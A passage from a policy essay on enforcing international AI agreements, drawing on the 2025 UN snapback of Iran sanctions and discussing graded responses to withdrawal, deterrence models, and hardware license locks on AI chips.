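2. *Draft.* Any Council member may propose a resolution to continue the sanctions relief. If nobody does so within ten days, the Council's president must.
3. *Vote.* The Council votes on the draft within 30 days of the notification.
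4. *Default.* If the Council has not adopted the draft, the old sanctions return at midnight GMT after the thirtieth day.

The notifying state can stop the 30-day countdown by telling the Council that the problem is solved. A complaining state was supposed to try the deal's own dispute procedure first. Security Council Report (2025), from an organisation that follows the Council's work, put that stage at up to 35 days, so the whole process could take 65.

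A Security Council resolution needs nine of the 15 votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members. If the Council had to vote to impose sanctions, Russia could block them alone. Under Resolution 2231, the Council instead votes on a draft to keep sanctions lifted, so any permanent member can bring them back by vetoing the draft.

### The attempts of 2020 and 2025

The United States tried to use snapback in August 2020, more than two years after it had left the deal. American lawyers relied on the text of Resolution 2231, which lists the United States by name among the participants and doesn't explain how a participant could lose that status. Thirteen of the other 14 Council members replied that the United States was no longer a participant because it had left the deal. The Council's president declined to act on the notification. In September the United States declared that the sanctions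 were back, and almost every other government ignored the declaration. The Biden administration dropped the claim in February 2021.

Britain, France and Germany (the E3) had stayed in the deal and so did not have this problem. They notified the Council on 28 August 2025. In the letter, E3 (2025), each government said it was acting individually, presumably so that the notification would survive a challenge to any one of them. According to the German Federal Foreign Office, they cited a stock of highly enriched uranium that the IAEA could no longer account for, more than nine times the amount from which a bomb might be made.

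Russia and China proposed a six-month extension of the relief instead. South Korea, which held the Council's presidency, put forward the required draft to continue the relief on 8 September, and the Council voted on the 19th. The draft got four votes in favour and nine against, with two abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Holds 10001st Meeting on Non-proliferation*. It needed nine votes in favour, so it failed without a veto. Holding the vote on continuing the relief still mattered, because Russia and China would have vetoed a resolution to impose sanctions.

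The Council rejected the Russian and Chinese draft a week later, and the sanctions returned on 27 September. They freeze Iranian assets abroad, ban arms deals and penalise work on ballistic missiles. The European Union restored its own oil and banking sanctions on 29 September.

### Sanctions without inspectors

Russia and China never accepted the result. The Russian Foreign Ministry (2025) argued that the European letter was not a valid notification, because the E3 had not finished the deal's dispute procedure. The E3, which had opened that procedure in January 2020, replied that they had fully complied with Resolution 2231. Russia also argues that the resolution expired on 18 October 2025, taking the Iranian nuclear issue off the Council's agenda. That argument fails if the notification was valid, because under Resolution 2231 the expiry does not apply once the old sanctions have returned.

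The E3 won the legal argument but still do not have a working system of enforcement. The return of the old resolutions revived a sanctions committee and a panel of experts to report violations. Before the vote, analysts told Security Council Report that Russia and China might obstruct both bodies, and the two countries did. The Council has to agree on the panel's members by consensus, so the panel never started work (Nichols 2026, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*). By August 2026, the dispute had also kept the Council from agreeing for eight months on who would lead its committees that year (Massoud 2026, *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock*).

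On 17 September 2026 Russia and China vetoed a resolution, supported by 11 members, to extend the panel's mandate. The sanctions remain in force, but the UN has no experts to monitor them. Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026) mentions one possible substitute, a team run by the United States and the E3, like the team that replaced the North Korea panel.

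Iran did not give way either. It had warned in 2015 that it would treat the return of sanctions as grounds to stop performing its side of the deal, and Resolution 2231 notes the warning. In November 2025 it cancelled an inspection arrangement it had reached with the IAEA two months earlier. A year later inspectors still had no access to the bombed sites, and the United States and the E3 accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Snapback was probably only a small part of the reason, because Iran had already suspended cooperation after the bombing of June 2025. But there is no sign that snapback made Iran more willing to admit inspectors.

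### What drafters can learn

Resolution 2231 did not define significant non-performance, the trigger for snapback. The E3 could therefore act without an inquiry that Russia or China might block, but they could also keep putting it off. The US government's *The United States Welcomes the Initiation of Snapback* (2025) notes that they could have acted at any point since 2019. They had reason to wait because snapback brought back every sanction at once and would probably end what was left of the deal, so they could use it only once. Smaller responses would have let them respond to each of Iran's small steps.

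By 2022 Iran could have enriched enough uranium for a bomb in about a week, far less than the Council's 30-day deadline. The mismatch could be as bad for AI. A training run of 10^27 FLOP on 100,000 H100s would be more than half finished by the end of the full 65-day procedure, and on the largest data centre of 2026 it would finish long before the procedure did. The first responses therefore have to start within a day or two.

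The 2020 dispute arose because the text did not cover a participant that had left. An AI agreement should let any remaining party start the response alone, and a party should lose that right as soon as it gives notice of withdrawal.

The agreed response should last as long as the treaty's limits do. The power to restore UN sanctions on Iran would have lapsed on 18 October 2025, and the E3 used it 51 days earlier. Such a deadline pushes governments to use a penalty before they lose it, even if talks might still succeed. The other side also knows how long it has to hold out.

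**Dependence on unwilling states.** The negotiators reversed the veto on the sanctions, but states could still veto the appointment of the people who would monitor them. An AI agreement has to reverse the default for every decision that the response needs, including appointments. Resolution 2231 did this for recommendations on nuclear trade with Iran, which took effect unless the Council rejected them within five working days.

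### A graded list for AI

The list below fits the model clause given earlier, which requires 12 months' notice and bans adding chips during that time. It applies to a party that follows the rules on leaving.

| When | Response | Automatic? |
|---|---|---|
| The day notice arrives | Inspectors stay permanently at the leaver's large data centres | Yes |
| The same day | Suppliers stop delivering AI chips and chip-making equipment to the leaver | Yes, if their export licences say so |
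| The same day | Companies that rent out computing power abroad stop renting the leaver's customers more than they already use | Yes |
| The day the party leaves | Suppliers end servicing, spare parts and software updates, and foreign data centres close the leaver's large accounts | Yes |
| The same day | The other parties are free to exceed the limits | The right is automatic, but each party decides whether to use it |
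| If the leaver then trains above the limit | Trade and financial sanctions, visa bans or protective action | No |

If a withdrawing party breaks the terms during its notice period, for instance by expelling inspectors, the measures planned for the day it leaves should take effect within a week. A party that breaks the limit without giving notice should face the same measures plus sanctions, so that cheating always has worse consequences than leaving openly.

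A response can be automatic if nobody can seriously dispute that the triggering event has happened and whoever carries out the response already has the power to do so. A written notice of withdrawal or the expulsion of inspectors meets the first condition, but a suspicion that researchers are working on a forbidden algorithm does not. Stopping chip sales can meet the second condition if governments prepare in advance. The Netherlands, for example, could license its chip-making machines on the condition that the licence lapses when the buyer's government gives notice. A minister who wanted to keep selling would then have to issue a new licence publicly, which is harder than doing nothing.

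The parties would still need a way to stop a step. Under the MIRI draft, a single founder could block a response. For this list, it would be better if each step went ahead on its date unless every remaining council member voted to hold it, with no vote for the country leaving. If China gave notice, the United States alone could insist on the response, and vice versa.

Cutting off chip supplies would work slowly. A withdrawing country would still have all its chips on the day it gave notice, but it would get no new ones while other countries' stocks grew. At NVIDIA's 2026 rate of production, a year without deliveries could more than halve the country's share of the world's chips. Under a tight cap on chip production, the loss would be much smaller. Closing a country's accounts with foreign cloud providers works within hours, but only if the country relies on rented chips.

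The cut would also affect the two founders very differently. The United States already denies China its best chips, so China would have little to lose unless the agreement first let it buy more. American officials might resist that, since more chips could also help China break out faster. If the United States left, the response would depend largely on Taiwan and the Netherlands. Taiwan relies on American weapons, and perhaps American troops, for its defence, so it is hard to imagine Taiwan refusing to make NVIDIA's chips because a treaty required it.

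### When a threat is believable

A threat deters only if the other side expects the threatener to carry it out. Gan works out when that is true of the most serious response on the list, restarting frontier development. Suppose one country has found its rival training in secret. It can keep waiting, which leaves control over advanced AI to the rival, or restart, which wins back a share of that control but costs money and makes a catastrophe more likely. Restarting is worth it if:

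(1 − p₂) × s × Z > (c − d) + (p₂ − p₁) × Y

Z is the value of control to the country, and s is the share of Z it would win in a race. Y is the value of survival apart from control. The chance of catastrophe is p₁ if only the rival races and p₂ if both do. The country loses c by developing AI and d by waiting.

In Gan's example, control is worth 4 and survival 1, and each country would win half of the control. The chance of catastrophe rises from 20% to 40% if both race. Developing costs 0.8 and waiting 0.2. The left side is 0.6 × 0.5 × 4 = 1.2, and the right side is 0.6 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.8. Restarting pays, but the margin is narrow enough for a single change to reverse the answer:

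| Change to Gan's example | Control regained | Cost of restarting | Does restarting pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 0.8 | Yes |
| A race carries a 60% chance of catastrophe | 0.8 | 1.0 | No |
| The country would win only 30% of control | 0.72 | 0.8 | No |
| The country values survival at 4 | 1.2 | 1.4 | No |
| The extra cost of developing is halved | 1.2 | 0.5 | Yes, by more |

The threat to restart fails for a country that is very afraid of a catastrophe or expects to lose the race. The country that fears a catastrophe is also the most likely to want a treaty. Its rival can see that fear and may conclude that the country would complain about a breakout and keep waiting. Paying for a hedge beforehand makes the threat more believable, because the country has already spent part of the cost of restarting.

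Gan also tries a lower estimate of the danger, in which a race between the two countries carries a 28% chance of catastrophe. The threat to restart is then believable from the first day, but a pause prevents less harm, so neither country will pay for much monitoring. The agreement lasts about three days at Gan's assumed monitoring cost and a little over five months at half that cost.

Supply cuts and other penalties can help when a rival is too afraid to restart, and Gan's numbers give a rough idea of how large they must be. A country that breaks out successfully gets a payoff of 3.2, against 2.5 for cooperating. If its rival won't restart, it keeps the 3.2 even after everyone knows, so the penalty must lower its payoff by more than 0.7. This is the relevant case for a lawful departure, since a state that gives notice hides nothing. If the rival would restart, a penalty strengthens the threat.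 With a penalty of 1.0 on any country caught cheating, deterrence would need about a third less monitoring, and the agreement in Gan's main example would last until about month 30 instead of month 18.9.

Penalties have their own credibility problem because they often hurt the country that imposes them. If the Dutch government stopped ASML's sales to China, the company would lose one of its largest markets. Similarly, the E3 could use snapback only by giving up what remained of the deal they were trying to save. Promises to take small steps are therefore easier to believe. A government might hesitate to end all trade with a former partner, but it would probably let inspectors stay longer, and the other steps could follow by default. The parties could also set up a fund to compensate the suppliers that lose most.

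### Lawful exits, mistakes and stockpiles

A state that follows the withdrawal clause has done nothing unlawful, but other states can still lawfully take many of the listed measures against it, because these only end benefits they had no duty to provide. No general rule of international law obliges a country to sell chips to another. World trade rules restrict export bans, but they have an exception for essential security interests, which governments already use to defend their chip controls. The treaty itself bans adding chips during the notice period, so stopping deliveries then only enforces what the leaving state agreed to. Freezing a lawful leaver's assets, or breaking some other treaty with it, would be much harder to defend, so those measures belong on the list of responses to cheating.

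Harsh consequences could also deter governments from joining. One answer is to take from a state that leaves lawfully only the chips, accounts and shared data centres that membership brought, so that it ends up no worse off than one that never joined. This should reassure smaller countries, but the listed consequences would then be very mild for a founder, since both founders would bring more computing power to the agreement than they got from it.

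Automatic steps can turn a mistake into a crisis. Suppose a camera fails in a Chinese data centre and the technical body wrongly reports that someone has broken a seal. If chip deliveries stopped that evening, Beijing might think the United States was planning to leave the treaty and start preparing to leave too. The parties can reduce this risk by making only reversible steps automatic and giving technicians from both sides a few days to check any equipment failure. The complaining party should also be able to stop the countdown, as under Resolution 2231. Release from the limits is the most dangerous step, because one party's restart could set off all the others, so it should remain a choice. Even with these safeguards, an automatic response would make it harder for governments to save an agreement by overlooking a violation, as they sometimes do.

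A state that plans to leave can also stockpile chips before it gives notice, much as Huawei stockpiled foreign memory. Aarne and Petrie list hoarding legal chips without built-in controls as one way to get around an agreement. A cap on each party's total chips would prevent the largest stockpiles, and the technical body could question a party whose orders suddenly rose. Losing access to spare parts and software updates would matter more each year, since a large data centre loses some machines every week. But none of these measures would stop the leaver from using the chips it already had, so unless those chips needed regular permission to run, the other responses would come too late to stop a training run that takes a few weeks.

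## AI chips whose licenses lapse when a state leaves

Most responses that parties can agree on in advance leave a departing state with the chips it already has. Chip licenses could make those chips stop working or slow down. A license is a digitally signed permission that expires after a set time, and a chip needs a valid one to run normally. If a state needed the other parties' help to renew its licenses, they could stop or slow its data centres by withholding that help.

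### How a chip checks its license

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, described a simple version that would run in a chip's firmware, the built-in software that controls how it works. Each license is a small file containing an allowance of work, the identity number of the one chip that can use it, and a serial number. The chip follows four steps:

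1. It looks for a license with its own identity number, a valid signature and a serial number it has not used before. Until it finds one, it refuses to do any computing.
2. It records the serial number in secure memory so that nobody can use the same license twice.
3. It adds the allowance to a meter and runs normally, and the meter counts down as it works.
4. When the meter reaches zero, it stops and looks for another license.

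Petrie measures work in clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor. The example license allows 10^15 cycles, enough to run an H100 for about a week. According to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), a license could also limit the number of operations, and an unlicensed chip could run at reduced capacity instead of shutting down.

The signature shows that a license is genuine. The license issuer has two linked numbers, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that the manufacturer builds into the chip. The issuer uses the private key to calculate a signature for a particular license file, and the chip uses the public key to check it. The public key can't be used to forge a signature, and any change to the file makes its signature invalid.

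Making chips depend on license renewals is safer than sending them an order to stop. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) point out in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that the owner controls what information reaches a chip and could block the order. If the owner blocked a renewal, the chip would shut down.

### From smuggling controls to treaties

Researchers first proposed this mechanism, offline licensing, mainly to deal with stolen and smuggled chips. Petrie credits it to two groups writing in 2024: Aarne, Fist and Withers at the Center for a New American Security, and Kulp and colleagues at the RAND Corporation. The chips don't need an internet connection, because their owner can send their identity numbers to a regulator and load the licenses that come back. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes another RAND proposal, the "fixed set", which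 would limit the connections between chips to keep them from forming large clusters. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) applies licensing to treaties. An international body could give each chip a budget of FLOP and pause large training runs by withholding the next budget.

When a license of this kind lapses, it stops a hospital's software as well as a forbidden training run. Petrie and colleagues proposed a more selective design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. It adds a second processor that sits between the AI chip and the outside world and can monitor all data going in and out. Both sit in a sealed enclosure that wipes its secret keys if anyone tampers with it. The second processors in a data centre could add up the compute used on a model across thousands of chips and block training past the limit. A license could then be required only for large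 training runs, so other work could continue if it lapsed.

### What exists in late 2026

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, an April 2026 survey, found that enforcement built into hardware "remains largely theoretical". But in 2024 Petrie concluded from NVIDIA's public documents that the H100 probably had the security features needed for a firmware version of such enforcement, and thought this version could reach existing chips within a year. NVIDIA had already restricted cryptocurrency mining on some of its processors in 2021, which Petrie thought was probably harder.

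Legislators have focused on finding chips rather than switching them off. *Tracking AI Chips*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, describes location verification as a key proposal for enforcing export controls. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require it or something similar. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March. That version would require, within a year of enactment, some way to tell whether exported chips had been diverted, such as on-site audits or location signals.

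The Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA's representatives had privately said they could meet the requirements. NVIDIA did not comment. In mid-November Congress was still negotiating whether to include the bill in the annual defence act. Even if the bill passes, a chip that only reports its location will keep working in a country that has left a treaty.

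### Who signs

Whether licenses work as a response to withdrawal depends on who holds the signing keys. Suppose the United States, China and a neutral body each hold one:

| Who must sign | Could a departing founder keep its chips running? | Could a rival stop the chips of a founder that complies? |
|---|---|---|
| The founder's own government | Yes | No |
| Any one of the three | Yes, by signing for itself | No |
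| All three | No | Yes |
| Any two of the three | Only if the neutral body signs too | Only if the neutral body also refuses |
| The rival alone | No | Yes |

Requiring any two signatures looks best, because neither founder acting alone could escape the lock or use it against the other. It also helps with restarting, because if China left, the United States and the neutral body could together sign licenses that freed American chips from the limit.

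This rule would give the neutral body a great deal of power. Aarne and Petrie warn that when only three parties sign, any two can make demands of the third. The treaty should therefore require the body to sign every renewal unless a state has given notice or expelled inspectors.

Licenses also help when a government says it has lost chips. The issuers can refuse to renew those chips' licenses, so the other parties don't have to decide whether to believe the government.

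### Ninety-day licenses and a year's notice

Suppose every chip in a member state needs a new 90-day license on day 0, day 90, day 180 and so on. The state gives 12 months' notice just after the renewal on day 0 and leaves on day 365. The result depends on what the issuers do after notice:

| Rule after notice | What happens to the chips | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| No more renewals | They stop on day 90 | The state loses its data centres nine months before it leaves, without having broken a rule |
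| Normal renewals until it leaves | They stop on day 450 | They can train without limit for 85 days after the treaty stops binding the state |
| Renewals, but none valid past day 365 | They stop on day 365 | Every service that runs on them stops too |
| Renewals that allow only approved models | They can't train above the limit after day 90, but services continue | The chips must reliably tell training from other work |

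At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, a site the size of Colossus 2 could do about 8 × 10^27 FLOP in the 85 days, more than any training run known by mid-2026. No license should therefore run past the date of exit unless it is limited to approved models.

Ninety days is also too long if the state breaks the rules. If it expelled inspectors on day 100, its chips would keep running until day 180. Weekly licenses would cut the delay to seven days at most, though the largest site could still perform about 7 × 10^26 FLOP in a week, somewhat more than xAI used for Grok 4. With very short licenses, a broken connection could shut down a law-abiding country's chips. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) suggests making licenses last for days, so that issuers have time to restore contact or send licenses another way. A reasonable compromise would be 30 days in normal times and a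 week once a state has given notice.

The last rule in the table also raises a legal problem. If the restriction on training never ended, it would still apply to the state's chips after the state had left the treaty, and few governments would consider that a right to withdraw.

Petrie and colleagues describe a milder arrangement, in which an owner locks its own chips to a rule for a fixed time and can't undo the lock early. Suppose each party locked its chips to the training limit for 455 days and renewed the lock every 90 days, so that it always had at least 365 days left. If a party skipped a renewal in order to leave, the others would notice that day, and its chips would stay locked for another year. The hardware would enforce the 12-month notice period without any foreign government holding a key.

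A rival that had renewed on the same day would stay locked for 90 days longer than the state that left. The parties could avoid this by taking turns renewing small batches of chips, so that neither got far ahead.

### Mutually assured compute destruction

Plan A relies on a much harsher form of the same idea, because the chips that accumulate under the deal would make a race after the deal collapsed far faster than one today. Under "mutually assured compute destruction", each country can disable the compute that the other builds under the deal.

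In the interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo describes a deal under which the United States would build nearly all its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China. Their chips would need regular encrypted "continue" messages from China to keep running. China would build in Canada and depend on messages from the United States. A country that detected a breach would stop sending the messages and destroy the other's data centres. Kokotajlo says the aim is to return to the situation before the deal.

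*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's authors, explains the choice of countries. The United States couldn't defend data centres in Mongolia, but it could wreck them as it left, which would keep them from China without anyone bombing them. If the sites were further from the rival, the two countries might fight over them, or neither might bother to destroy them. Both countries would then fall back on "cold storage", chip reserves sized by prior agreement to reflect the balance before the deal. One member of the AI Futures Project puts the chance that an international slowdown breaks down or badly degrades within ten years at about 50%.

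The proposal is closely related to MAIM, the idea that rivals will sabotage any project that threatens to dominate them. Hendrycks complained that Plan A had not credited MAIM, and the Plan A team promised to add a footnote. The main difference is that a country relying on MAIM would have to attack sites that their owner was trying to protect, while under Plan A the owner agrees beforehand to put them within its rival's reach. This should make the response faster and less likely to start a war. Aarne and Petrie had suggested in 2025 that blocs of states could each hold licenses that the others' chips needed, and called this a less explosive variant of MAIM. They didn't expect anyone to use this power often, and thought its main effect would be to help states that were behind persuade the leaders to slow down or share their technology.

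Forethought doubts that a government would carry out Plan A's threat. In nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation stops each side from attacking, but under Plan A it could stop each side from punishing a breach. If the United States broke the deal, China could respond and see both countries lose their data centres, or it could race and keep its own. To prevent quick rebuilding, China would also have to destroy chip factories and robot-run industry, which by then might be most of the physical economy. China would also lose ground to the United States, because under Plan A it would have 20% of the world's compute in 2040, against 35% for the United States, but only 8% of the chips in cold storage, against 80%.

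More countries would complicate matters. If Europe reached the frontier and put some of its data centres near China and others near the United States, neither China nor the United States could disable all of Europe's data centres alone. Forethought points out that Europe and China could then race together and the United States couldn't stop them.

Forethought raises the possibility of letting highly reliable AI systems bomb data centres without human approval when they detect a breach. That would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could destroy much of the world's economy. Letting chip licenses lapse seems a better automatic response, since the issuers can renew them the next day if the alarm was false. Licenses wouldn't make the threat fully believable, because a government afraid of losing its own chips could keep renewing a cheating state's licenses. Critics have also complained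 that Plan A lacks decision procedures, so it is unclear who would decide that a breach had happened.

### Older chips, new factories and tampering

Petrie, citing Aarne, Fist and Withers, estimated in 2024 that a hardware version of the locks could reach new chips in two to four years. If manufacturers started now, that would mean late 2028 at the earliest. Kokotajlo's median forecast is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, so the locks could arrive slightly too late to be useful.

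Older chips without these licenses would remain in use, and less than 3% of the world's stock would fill a site the size of Colossus 2. If a cap allowed only enough new chips to maintain that stock, replacing all the older ones would take about five years. Firmware updates could add licenses to some of them sooner, but with weaker protection. The rest would need inspectors, or their owners could unplug them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that others could check whether chips are unplugged by measuring a site's power use.

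A state that makes its own chips can build them without license locks. Aarne and Petrie accept this but expect the switch to unlocked chips to be gradual, which would give other states time to react. At present even China would be slow to switch, because it still relies on foreign parts for many of its AI chips.

Tampering is the hardest problem to assess, because a departing government would have the chips in its own buildings, along with laboratories and experts. Petrie's 2025 design spreads thousands of small security circuits through each chip, each controlling something the chip needs to work. Ten thousand of them would take up only about 0.5% of an H100. But the design is mainly meant to stop a well-funded private group from secretly unlocking 10,000 or more chips. Petrie treats resisting a government as a more ambitious goal, which a treaty would have to meet from the start.

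The parties would also have to trust the factories. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each bloc could make the sealed enclosures for the other's chips, so both would have a reason to make them strong. Inspectors could also examine one finished device in every thousand. If someone slipped 1,000 altered devices into production, the inspectors would have a 63% chance of picking at least one.

If a lock failed for only one state, that state could train at full speed while its rivals' chips were still limited, which could be worse than having no lock. Aarne and Petrie therefore think an agreement that only verifies what chips do would probably be more stable than one that also locks them, because the other states could respond as soon as they detected a breach. The two-signature rule reduces the danger by letting the remaining parties release their own chips, but they would have to practise doing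 it quickly.

### Fear of foreign control

Many governments would see a foreign-held key as a threat to their economies. As companies hand more work to AI, whoever held the key could shut down much of a country's business by stopping its chips, and might use that power in a dispute over trade or territory.

Countries that import their chips already depend on American export licenses, so shared keys could be an improvement for them. If a signature from any one of the United States, China or the neutral body were enough to renew a chip's license, the chips would stop only if all three refused. But the United States or China could then keep renewing licenses for an ally that had left the treaty.

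The founders have more to lose, and sharing keys wouldn't fully reassure them. Narrow licenses would help more. Petrie and colleagues propose a set of permanent permissions, which they compare to a bill of rights. Small clusters could always run anything, and large ones could always run models that the authorities had approved as safe. A founder that lost its licenses could then no longer train frontier systems but would keep most of its services. However, nobody could reliably correct a mistake in a permanent permission, and an approved model might later turn out to be dangerous.

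Mutual exposure is the weakest of the three reassurances. Each founder would hesitate to switch off the other's chips if its own would shut down too, but that hesitation would protect a state that broke the treaty as well as one that complied. The exposure would also be unequal, since the United States has far more compute to lose than China.

The founders seem unlikely to let anyone else switch off all their chips. They might accept locks that they set themselves on training clusters, with an end date that everyone knows. Other members could not use these locks to punish a state for leaving, but the locks would make the promised warning time much harder to evade.

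Manufacturers can add the hardware before governments settle these questions. A chip that can check for a license works normally until someone requires a license. Chips made without the feature could still be running years after a treaty takes effect.
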